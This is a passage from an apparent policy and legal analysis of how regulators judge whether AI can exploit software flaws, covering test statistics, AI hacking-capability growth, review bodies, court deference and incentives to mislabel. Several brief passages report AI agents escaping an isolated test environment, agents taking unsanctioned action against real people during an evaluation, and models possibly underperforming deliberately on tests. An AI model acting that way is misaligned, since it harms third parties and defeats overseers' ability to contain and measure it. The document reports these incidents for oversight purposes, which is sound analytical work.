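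| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| about 5,800 | 0.05% | 5% |

These rates are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero, but a short test can rule out very little. ExploitGym allowed one attempt per flaw, so a failure there is consistent with a success rate as high as 95%. To show that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, a tester would need about 5,800 failures in a row. At GPT-5.5's average cost in ExploitGym, the tester's attempts would come to about $200,000 for a single flaw, and the attacker's to about $3,500.

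However, attempts on the same flaw may not be independent. Twenty copies of one model with the same instructions can all misunderstand the flaw in the same way. If the test machine lacks a necessary file, every attempt fails, and the 20 failures provide no more evidence than one. An early mistake can also affect the rest of a long run. One model that Kang and colleagues tested stopped after an average of 66 turns when the summary of its earlier work described a stage as impossible, compared with 116 otherwise.

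Dependence between attempts also affects the attacker. Suppose one in seven combinations of model, tools and instructions always works on a flaw, and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one combination and repeats it 100 times has a 14% chance of success, the same as with one attempt. Trying 20 independently chosen combinations once each raises the chance to 95%. For 20 failures to count as 20 independent pieces of evidence, a tester therefore has to vary the model, tools and instructions, as a determined attacker would.

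### Proving that AI can, and that it cannot

One success can be enough to prove that AI can exploit a flaw. The strongest evidence is an exploit that works through the flaw in question on a fresh copy of the affected system, with its usual protections on and only the information an attacker could get. Xiao and colleagues came close to this when they reran each Windows exploit on a new machine as an ordinary user. Repeated success on a standard installation would support a general label such as CISA's, if the agent also automated finding and reaching its targets. A cloud provider under FedRAMP would need a test on a copy of its own service.

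Over two weeks, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of AISI's own research platform. They found one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Unlike a benchmark score, this result applies directly to AISI's platform.

ExploitGym provides a rough measure of how much weaker a failure is as evidence. Its creators told Epoch AI that an estimated 60% to 70% of the 898 flaws let an attacker run code when the protections are off. At 65%, about 584 are exploitable. Mythos Preview exploited 157, so about 427 of the 741 flaws on which it failed were exploitable too. A failure by the strongest model in the test therefore lowered the probability that a flaw was exploitable from 65% to only 58%. At least 82 of the 741 are known to be exploitable because other models or longer runs exploited them.

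The claim that AI cannot exploit a flaw covers every model, budget and approach an attacker might use, including models that the tester can't get or that nobody has built yet. The tested model may also deliberately underperform. More thorough tests can be more dangerous. AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off, and its *Incident Report* describes how it discovered in July 2026 that agents in a routine evaluation had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

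A series of careful tests in which the AI fails every time can support a narrower claim, such as that one model with a given setup and budget succeeds less than 14% of the time. Such a claim could help an agency decide which of two flaws to patch first, but it would not be enough to rebut FedRAMP's presumption about automation.

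## How quickly a judgment of exploitability goes out of date

A correct judgment that attackers cannot exploit a flaw can become wrong later. This can happen when the flaw's circumstances change, for instance when someone publishes exploit code or an agency connects the affected machine to the internet. It can also happen when AI becomes more capable, usually because someone releases a stronger model.

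A stronger AI model can change thousands of judgments of exploitability at once without leaving a trace in the public records of those flaws, whereas news about a flaw normally changes one judgment at a time and leaves a trace that an analyst can notice.

### How scores and labels move

A flaw's EPSS score can change a lot in its first month, as CVE-2025-68613's did. Martinuz and Ceravolo compared their whole sample's rankings on day 7 and day 30 after publication. The list of top-scoring flaws changed more under CVSS, but the largest moves across the full ranking were bigger under EPSS. The list of urgent flaws can therefore stay stable while flaws further down the ranking move a lot.

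No published study seems to have examined the scores that flaws had just before attackers first used them. The nearest result comes from Koscinski and colleagues, who found that only about a fifth of KEV-listed flaws had reached a score of 0.5 before listing. CISA lists a flaw after the first attack, so the share that had reached 0.5 before that attack cannot be higher.

There also seems to be no published count of how often CISA revises its automation labels. A researcher could count the revisions by comparing copies of CISA's public collection from different dates.

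### How soon attacks follow publication

VulnCheck keeps its own list of exploited flaws, which is longer than CISA's. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers the 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. The median time from a CVE's publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

Attackers had exploited 23% of these flaws on or before publication day. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) puts that share at about 29% in 2025 and 24% in 2024, so there is no clear trend. Roughly 200 flaws, or 40%, had evidence of exploitation within 31 days of publication. For the other 60%, a label from publication day was more than a month old when the evidence appeared.

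The number of flaws exploited within 31 days was about the same as in 2024 and 2025, so the shorter median probably comes from flaws that attackers first used in their second or third month. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reports a much sharper change for severe flaws. It confirmed exploitation of 146 newly disclosed flaws with CVSS scores of 7 or more in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. The two companies count different sets of flaws, and either count can rise because detection has improved.

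The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* stated that the time available to fix a flaw after disclosure had shrunk to days in some cases (*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025)). This is compatible with a median of 80 days, because the fastest attacks come well before the median.

The official record can also omit flaws that attackers are already using. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's decoys, which are real vulnerable machines, recorded attacks using 61 of the 495 flaws. CISA had added only 12 of those 61 to the KEV catalog when Garrity wrote.

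### How fast AI's hacking ability is growing

Researchers track this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

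The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports similar work by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals for comparison. METR, a research nonprofit, measures software engineering, a broader skill related to hacking.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Time for a fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, hacking tasks since 2019 | 9.8 months | 19.6 months |
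| AISI, hacking tasks, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Lyptus Research, hacking tasks since 2024 | 5.7 months | 11.4 months |
| AISI, hacking tasks, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 9.4 months |
| METR, software tasks since late 2024, as calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 8.4 months |

AISI's February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of faster growth. None of the estimates includes GPT-6 Astra or the other models of autumn 2026.

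### A rule of thumb for when a label will flip

If the main obstacle to automating an attack is the skilled work it requires, these growth rates give a rough forecast of when a "no" label should become a "yes":

time until the label flips = doubling time × log₂(task length needed / task length manageable now)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still required. Suppose an expert needs 16 hours to adapt an attack to each new target, and the best AI agents can manage four-hour tasks. Getting from four hours to 16 takes two doublings. If each doubling takes five months, the label changes in 10 months.

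Now suppose a developer releases a model seven months ahead of trend, which is Epoch AI's estimate of Mythos Preview's lead. The release raises the manageable task length from four hours to about 10.6 at once, and the label has only three months left before it is wrong. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the lead was three to 13 months, so the label could have seven months left or could already be wrong. Applying that lead here is an approximation, because Epoch AI measured it on an index of benchmark scores, not on task length.

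In the home router example discussed earlier, a specialist needed two weeks, or about 80 working hours, to adapt the attack to each device. Under the same rule, the flaw would become practical to exploit after about 22 months, well within the five years of support that the Cyber Resilience Act normally requires.

### Where the rule breaks down

How long a judgment of exploitability lasts depends heavily on the required success rate. According to Flare's *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity*, METR found that Mythos could complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time and 16-hour tasks 50% of the time. If hacking tasks followed the same pattern, a "not exploitable" label that assumed AI couldn't complete a 16-hour task would already be wrong at a 50% success rate, but would have about 12 months left at 80%. A 50% success rate is enough for an attacker who can easily try again.

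The length of task that AI can now manage is also becoming impossible to measure. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, with the longest taking 12, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Without the limit on tokens, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. Public tests have the same problem. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that his company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He added that such tests are still far from measuring whether an agent can do something dangerous in a real environment.

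Harder tests may not stay unsolved for long either. AISI built a simulated network called Zero Energy with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026), AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

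A smooth doubling curve poorly describes a change from no successes to success in every completed run. Other tests of the same two generations of models found large but uneven gains. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. A flaw's label could therefore stay correct through several releases and then become wrong with the next.

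A judgment of exploitability can go out of date even when no new model is released. A later version of Mythos Preview, under the same name, became the first model to complete AISI's "Cooling Tower" range, in three of ten attempts. The software that runs a model as an agent also affects what the model can exploit. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites AgentFlow, which automatically searches for better versions of this software, as evidence of how much the software can add to an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). Once someone publishes such software, any attacker can use it.

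The rule also doesn't account for who has the model, and attackers may not have access to the best one. Flare expects open-weight models to stay six to 18 months behind, which would delay the flip in the 10-month example to between 16 and 28 months for attackers limited to those models. But the gap can be shorter. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026. The model completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an attack of this kind in AISI's tests only about three months earlier.

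Attackers can also get around restrictions on closed models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it attributes largely to attackers combining available hacking software with capable open models or with model access from illegal resellers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, which is a reason to recheck old flaws labelled "not automatable".

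Finally, no number of doublings will remove an obstacle that doesn't depend on the amount of work, such as the locked data center around the button in the earlier example.

### What happens when thousands of labels change at once

Under CISA's table, most of the extra work would come from machines that outsiders cannot reach. If an unlisted flaw on such a machine becomes automatable, its deadline changes from the next upgrade to 60 days. In the earlier example of an agency with 50,000 open flaws, the deadline could change for as many as 30,000 of them.

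Suppose steady AI progress changes 100 of those 30,000 labels a week, and the agency has enough staff to fix 100 flaws a week. A model seven months ahead of trend would change about 3,000 labels at once. If the 60 days run from the date of relabelling, staff would have less than nine weeks to do 30 weeks' work. If AI progress then returned to its earlier trend, few labels would change over the following seven months, so the total work would be the same but more of it would be due at once.

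Fixing 3,000 flaws may take far fewer than 3,000 updates. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports these figures as signs of how many flaws AI is uncovering. Many deadlines can therefore fall at once even if no label changes. Large updates save installation time, but they are harder to test, and one faulty fix can delay all the others.

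Hurried patches can also break systems. In the earlier cost comparison, hurrying made sense if the chance of a break-in was above 1%. Suppose staff have so many patches that they install some without testing them, and each untested patch has a 2% chance of causing a $500,000 outage. That raises the expected cost of hurrying an untested patch from $20,000 to $30,000, so hurrying it makes sense only if the chance of a break-in is above 1.5%.

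A series of outages in November 2026 drew attention to this risk. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, lists failures at Microsoft on 11 November, the Federal Aviation Administration on 13 November, JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and Apple and the National Security Agency on 17 November. The aviation failure stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that hostile actors had caused them.

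Officials have linked only the NSA's outage to urgent security patching. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, and the authorities had called for immediate updates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems, including the NSA's, did "not come back up" as expected after this patching. The agency itself described the work as scheduled routine maintenance.

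The other cases are weaker evidence about hurried patches. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI had not caused the outage. Apple blamed an internal update, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. These failures show how much damage a faulty change can do, but not how often urgent patches fail, because nobody counted the urgent patches that worked.

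### Keeping judgments current

A rule could give each label an expiry date, as some experts do with certificates under HIPAA. The rule of thumb helps to choose the date. A label that should flip in 10 months could expire after three, which leaves room for a model seven months ahead of trend. The router flaw's label, with about 22 months left, could last 15. An expiry date is easy to enforce, but a label can still become wrong the day after an analyst renews it. The rule must also state what happens if nobody reviews an expired label. Defaulting to "yes" is safer, but it creates another batch of deadlines if many labels expire together, so the dates should be spread out.

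Reviewing labels after each major model release responds more directly to the cause, but it is difficult to define "major" so that it includes a better version of an existing model or better agent software. At ten minutes each, checking all of CISA's roughly 154,000 labelled CVEs would also take more than 25,000 hours. Analysts could avoid most of this work by recording the reason for each "no" and estimating how many hours an expert would need to exploit the flaw. If a new model could handle tasks that take an expert 10.6 hours, up from four, analysts could start with the flaws between those two lengths and skip any that need someone to press a physical button.

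Live data feeds, such as the daily EPSS scores, work best for news about individual flaws. But a duty tied to a daily score could start on Monday and end on Wednesday. *ThreatLens* (2026) offers a slower alternative, ranking flaws once a week on the evidence available by then and giving analysts a short list to review. A law could also keep a duty in force for a minimum period. EPSS publishes its past daily scores, so an auditor can check which flaws were above a cut-off on a given day. A feed based on attacks still won't reflect a stronger AI model until someone has used that model in an attack.

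A safety margin takes effect before the stronger model arrives. The rule treats a flaw as automatable if AI is likely to be able to exploit it within a chosen period. The required margin is

2^(months covered / doubling time).

If the length of tasks AI can manage doubles every five months, covering the next 12 months takes a margin of about 5.3 times. If AI can manage four-hour tasks now, every flaw that takes an expert up to 21 hours to exploit counts as automatable. Also allowing for a jump equal to seven months of progress raises the margin to about 14 times and the limit to 56 hours. Larger margins produce more false positives, so staff must hurry to fix flaws that AI cannot yet exploit. FedRAMP's presumption about automation goes furthest, because it applies however much work the attack would need.

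For stronger AI models, combining a margin with an expiry date is probably the most dependable choice, because neither requires anyone to recognize the decisive release in time. The expiry date is necessary because a 12-month margin runs out after 12 months. Live feeds can shorten the deadline for a particular flaw when news about it appears.

Deadlines could still bunch after an unexpectedly large jump, but advance notice would help. If a developer gives the government early access to a model under Executive Order 14409, CISA could use that time to find the labels most likely to change and schedule the new deadlines in batches, starting with machines that outsiders can reach.

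## Who makes the judgment and how it can be challenged

The people who know most about an attack often lack the legal power to judge it. For example, CISA can prepare for a stronger AI model only if it learns what the model can exploit, and the model's developer usually knows that first.

### Six possible judges

Current rules use, or could use, six kinds of judge:

| Judge | Expertise | Access to the strongest models | Independence | Speed | Ways to challenge it |
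|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, such as CISA | Broad on flaws, limited on each owner's setup | Depends on developers | High | Quick for many new CVEs, but many older ones have no label | Correction requests, possibly courts |
| Regulated company, such as a cloud provider | Best on its own systems | Only what developers let it use | Low, because a "yes" costs it money | Two to seven days under FedRAMP's recommendations | FedRAMP can investigate |
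| FIRST, through EPSS | Statistics on past attacks | Not part of the scoring | Fairly high, though the company running the model sells support | Daily | Outsiders can test the accuracy but not inspect the code |
| AI developer | Best on its own model | Full for its own, limited for rivals' | Low | Before release | Outside review, if the developer allows it |
| NSA's classified test | High on hacking | Depends on developers volunteering | No stake in sales, but a likely user of the models | Up to 30 days of early access | None under the order |
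| Court after a breach | Relies on expert witnesses | Through experts, if at all | Highest | Often years | Appeal |

None of them combines the best access with full independence. The NSA comes close, but it is not fully independent because it is likely to use the models it classifies. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

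Judging exploitability involves separate questions, so a rule can assign them to different judges. CISA's directive already divides them between CISA and the agencies, and a developer could also report how its new model performed against known flaws. The developer's report would be the hardest to check, so it would most need an outside reviewer.

### What outside review adds

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models. The company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions where the consequences could be severe. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it also disclosed that for 11 months it had overlooked a gap in a safety filter for chemical and biological risks.

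METR, the research nonprofit that measures time horizons, examined the misalignment rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

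A regulator who compared only the two ratings would have seen that they agreed, but the reasons behind them determine how long a rating stays valid. A rating based on proven safeguards might still hold for the next model, while one based on limited capabilities needs a new review whenever capabilities improve. The review concerned misalignment, not hacking ability, but the same applies to a developer's claim that its model cannot exploit a certain kind of flaw.

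Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted parts of it, but did neither. The terms have since changed. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors since 15 October, and that the company cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

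A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, examined the risk of AI automating AI research, using extensive non-public data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold. If a legal duty had depended on that threshold, the developer and the reviewer could have disagreed about whether the duty applied.

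The public cannot easily settle such a disagreement. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment.

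Secrecy is easier to justify for exploits, since attackers may learn how to carry out an attack from published proof that it works. A reasonable compromise would be to let an outside reviewer see everything and publish its conclusion, its main reason and a description of what it had to leave out.

### The federal clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 also tries to bring the government and AI developers closer together. It told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in which companies take part voluntarily. According to the order's text on the White House website, its tasks are to:

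- coordinate the search for flaws, so that organizations do not duplicate each other's scans
- discover flaws and validate them, which means checking that they are real
- rank the fixes and coordinate the distribution of patches.

The government launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun to take in and rank flaws. But the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

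In August CISA released the part that handles reports. It validates AI-generated reports and removes duplicates within VINCE, the Carnegie Mellon platform that CISA uses to tell software makers about flaws. By early September the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War were jointly managing Gold Eagle, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

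Gold Eagle coordinates fixes but does not require them. None of the four questions that set an agency's deadline concerns Gold Eagle's ranking, so a high rank has no direct legal effect. Validation could still improve the evidence behind CISA's labels if testers also recorded whether an attack needed human help, because confirming that a flaw exists does not show this.

The clearinghouse depends on companies reporting what they find. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, says companies may hesitate to report flaws that have no fix yet because it is unclear what legal protection they would get. The Wiley Rein alert cites a 2015 law that protects companies that share cyber threat information, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

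Funding is also uncertain because the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. The service also warns that a federal store of sensitive model details and threat data could attract attackers. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch first.

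### When courts defer to a forecast

US courts rarely replace an agency's technical forecast with their own. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), an environmental group challenged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption, explaining that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science.

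Courts' deference to agencies has limits. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, decided the same month, the court overturned an agency's withdrawal of a rule on airbags and automatic seatbelts because the agency had not adequately explained its decision. An agency must consider the relevant evidence and explain how that evidence supports its conclusion.

*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the practice of courts accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and courts must now decide for themselves what the statute means. The decision left deference on facts and forecasts in place. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court cited *Baltimore Gas* with approval.

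None of these cases concerned software flaws, so applying them to exploitability is inference. Suppose Congress passed a law requiring companies to fix "automatable" flaws within three days. A court would probably decide for itself whether an attack by an AI agent counts as automated, unless the law left the definition to CISA. The court would probably defer to CISA on whether an agent could exploit a particular flaw. But if CISA's database labeled a flaw only "yes", the label would be difficult to defend under *State Farm*. Adding a sentence to each label that names the evidence would help CISA in court.

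### Private scores and secret thresholds

A law that started a duty when an EPSS score passed 10% would give the private body that produces the scores influence over other companies' obligations. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Private bodies may still assist an agency if the agency keeps control.

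The most useful recent comparison is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telephone companies to subsidize services, and a private company projects how much the program will need. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three, partly because the FCC makes the final decision and the company only advises it.

EPSS also produces projections. The FCC has one set of figures to check each quarter, but EPSS publishes more than 318,000 scores a day, too many for any agency to review individually. A law would probably be safer if CISA approved each version of the model and could override any score. This is an inference from the FCC case. The objection is weaker for a directive that binds only federal agencies.

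The EU has a similar principle. In *Meroni* (1958), its Court of Justice held that an EU institution could delegate clearly defined executive powers, subject to supervision, but not wide discretion. In a 2014 case about short selling, the court applied the principle less strictly to an EU agency whose powers had precise limits and were open to court review. EU legislators who wanted to use EPSS would therefore be wise to set the cut-off themselves and let companies challenge the result. No court has settled how *Meroni* would apply to a score that changes daily.

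A classified threshold can raise a problem of fair notice, the principle that the government may not punish people for breaking a rule they had no way of knowing. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against broadcasters because the FCC had changed its indecency policy after the broadcasts. The NSA's threshold doesn't raise this problem now because the executive order attaches no penalty to it. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that disagrees with its classification cannot appeal under the order.

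If Congress attached a penalty to the same threshold, developers would have a strong argument that they lacked fair notice. The government could answer it by telling each developer the threshold in confidence, and the order already allows agencies to share assessments "as appropriate". A federal appeals court required a similar compromise in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), after the president ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms near a US Navy site. The court held that the company had a right to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, but not the classified material. That right might not be enough for an AI developer, because the evidence about hacking ability may be almost entirely classified, but the question is untested.

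### Judgment after a breach

A court may have to decide whether a company should have patched a flaw after attackers have used it. The classic test for negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. This is the earlier cost comparison in another form, except that *L* includes losses to other people.

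Suppose hurrying a patch costs a company $20,000, and a break-in would cost it $2 million and its customers another $3 million. If the company counted only its own losses, it would hurry when the chance of a break-in was above 1%. The Hand formula counts the customers' losses too, which lowers the threshold to $20,000 / $5,000,000, or 0.4%. A company that didn't hurry to patch a flaw with a 0.6% chance of a break-in would therefore be negligent under the formula, even though waiting made business sense.

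Hindsight makes the test harder to apply fairly. If a company postpones 1,000 fixes and each delay has a 0.1% chance of leading to a break-in, it should expect about one break-in. Each delay is still reasonable, because the expected loss of $5,000 is less than the $20,000 cost of the fix. But the court sees only the flaw that attackers used, and jurors who know the outcome may overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. The company's best defense is a dated record of why it postponed all 1,000 fixes.

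Following common practice is not a complete defense either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed the weather forecasts and lost their barges in a storm off the US east coast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Similarly, organizations took a median of 43 days in 2025 to patch flaws listed in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, but matching that median would not prove that a company took reasonable care.

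Courts could also judge a company's conduct against CISA's deadlines. The deadlines do not bind private companies, so missing one would not alone prove negligence. A plaintiff could still offer the three-day deadline as evidence of what careful organizations do, and the Wiley Rein alert calls such directives "a useful framework" for private companies. The comparison is fair only if CISA's table would have given the flaw a three-day deadline. A defendant could use the same table to argue that 60 days was reasonable for an unlisted flaw on an internal machine. No known court ruling addresses this use of the directive.

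Insurers may adopt the standard sooner. In *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise*, the trade journalist Rosanes (2026) notes that patching speed already features heavily in applications for cyber insurance and predicts that the directive will give insurers a sharper measure. If so, companies should be careful about what they promise insurers. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy because the customer, International Control Services, had allegedly misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to cancel it.

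### Contesting a label within three days

Suppose CISA labels a flaw automatable on Monday 7 December, and a contractor that runs an exposed server for an agency has until Thursday to fix it. The contractor believes that the attack needs a victim to click a link, and that the label should therefore be "no" and the deadline 14 days.

It can report the mistake on the public page where CISA manages its flaw data. *Why I spend my nights correcting CISA's vulnerability data*, by a co-founder of Volerion, which sells competing data, describes more than 50 such reports that corrected the data on hundreds of flaws. In several, CISA had overlooked that the attack required a victim to open a page. These reports concerned CVSS severity ratings rather than automation labels, but the same evidence could support changing the label. CISA has not promised an answer within three days.

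Outsiders can also argue that a vulnerability is more urgent. In June, CISA opened nominations for the KEV catalog to researchers, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), from the blog Disclose.io. A successful nomination can shorten a deadline or add a forensic check.

A lawsuit would be too slow. Courts also normally require proof of irreparable harm before they suspend a duty at short notice, and the contractor would struggle to show that a few days of overtime caused such harm. Under the standard disputes clause in federal contracts, a contractor must keep working while a dispute is pending, so it would have to patch by Thursday and seek its extra costs later, if the contract allows that.

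The government can lawfully require people to comply before they get a hearing when the danger is urgent. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors stop work at a dangerous mine before any hearing. The mine's operator could ask for temporary relief and get a decision within five days. Even five days would be too slow for a three-day patch deadline.

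A faster procedure would help most when patching is risky, as with an old payment system that might not restart. Under US aviation law, when the Federal Aviation Administration orders an urgent repair, an aircraft's operator can propose another way to achieve an acceptable level of safety. CISA could similarly keep the label at "yes" but give an agency or its contractor longer to install the patch if they block the vulnerable function in the meantime. A reviewer would then only have to check whether the block works, which is easier to establish in a day than whether any attacker could automate the attack.

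## How the regulated can misclassify, and what deters them

A company that writes its own labels can quietly choose the one that gives it more time, while a contractor that thinks a label is wrong can challenge it openly.

There are no enforcement cases yet under the new American deadlines, so evidence on how people will behave has to come from related disputes, experiments and other regulated fields.

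### When a false label pays

If a company considers only its own money, a false "not exploitable" label pays when

*S* > *d* × *F*,

where *S* is the saving from not hurrying, *d* the chance that a regulator detects and proves the false label, and *F* the penalty.

Suppose a false label lets a cloud provider fix a flaw at its next maintenance session instead of within four days, saving it $50,000, and the penalty for the false label is $1 million. With a 2% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $20,000, so the provider gains $30,000 on average by mislabeling the flaw. With a 10% chance, the expected penalty is $100,000, so it loses $50,000 on average. The provider breaks even when the chance of detection is 5%.

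The value of *d* depends on proof as well as detection. If a regulator finds 20% of false labels but can prove recklessness in only one in ten of those cases, *d* is 2%. Better evidence of intent can therefore deter as much as more inspections. Waiting can also hurt the provider. If waiting adds a 1% chance of a break-in that would cost the provider $2 million, the gain when *d* is 2% falls from $30,000 to $10,000.

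A provider that does this 40 times saves $2 million. If the regulator has an independent 2% chance of catching each wrong label, it has a 55% chance of catching at least one. If each one caught is fined separately, expected fines total only $800,000, so the provider still profits. But if the first discovery ends a certification worth $10 million, the expected loss is about $5.5 million. FedRAMP's warning that reckless labeling will harm a provider's certification could therefore deter providers more than fines if they believe it, though the largest may not, given how FedRAMP treated Microsoft.

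### Four ways to gain time

The most direct way to misclassify a flaw is to label it optimistically. Staff find one reason an attack would probably fail and stop looking for ways it could succeed. In the earlier example of the file-conversion flaw, the label made a difference of 60 days.

An agency can achieve nearly as much under CISA's directive by declaring a machine unexposed, because each agency judges exposure itself. For an unlisted, automatable flaw that gives total control, this changes the patch deadline from three days to 60. Such claims can go unchecked. In one AI testing incident, according to the Iowa Department of Justice's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI "failed to confirm" that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated, and an agent escaped from it. This is only an analogy, since OpenAI had no patch deadline to avoid and the letter describes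 a failure to check, not a lie.

A provider can also gain time by delaying the evaluation, even if its label is accurate, because FedRAMP's timeframe starts only when the evaluation ends. If a Class C provider takes 30 days to evaluate instead of the recommended five, a four-day target falls 34 days after discovery instead of nine. But this method is the easiest to detect, because the monthly report must include both the discovery date and the date the evaluation ended.

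Finally, a company can avoid testing its systems with AI so that it never learns an attack works. Whether this helps depends on how the rule treats what isn't known. If a provider doesn't know whether an attack can be automated, FedRAMP presumes that it can, so the provider gains nothing on that question. The Cyber Resilience Act bans sales of products with *known* exploitable vulnerabilities, which gives manufacturers some reason not to look for them, but the Act also requires regular product testing, which limits this.

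Each of these can also happen by mistake. The signs below would help an investigator tell the difference, though none is conclusive.

| What happened | Suggests an honest error | Suggests a deliberate one |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic label | The record names a plausible obstacle, and the company's other errors go both ways | The same stock sentence covers many flaws, and nearly every error buys time |
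| Machine wrongly declared unexposed | Someone changed the network after the last check | Staff had already reported the connection |
| Late evaluation | All evaluations slowed down during a surge of findings | Serious flaws waited longer than trivial ones |
| No test with AI | The company had no access to a capable model, or the test could have damaged the service | The company tests other systems with AI but skips those with costly deadlines |

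An investigator should also judge a label by what the company could have known at the time, because a stronger AI model can later make an honest label wrong.

### Reasons to exaggerate

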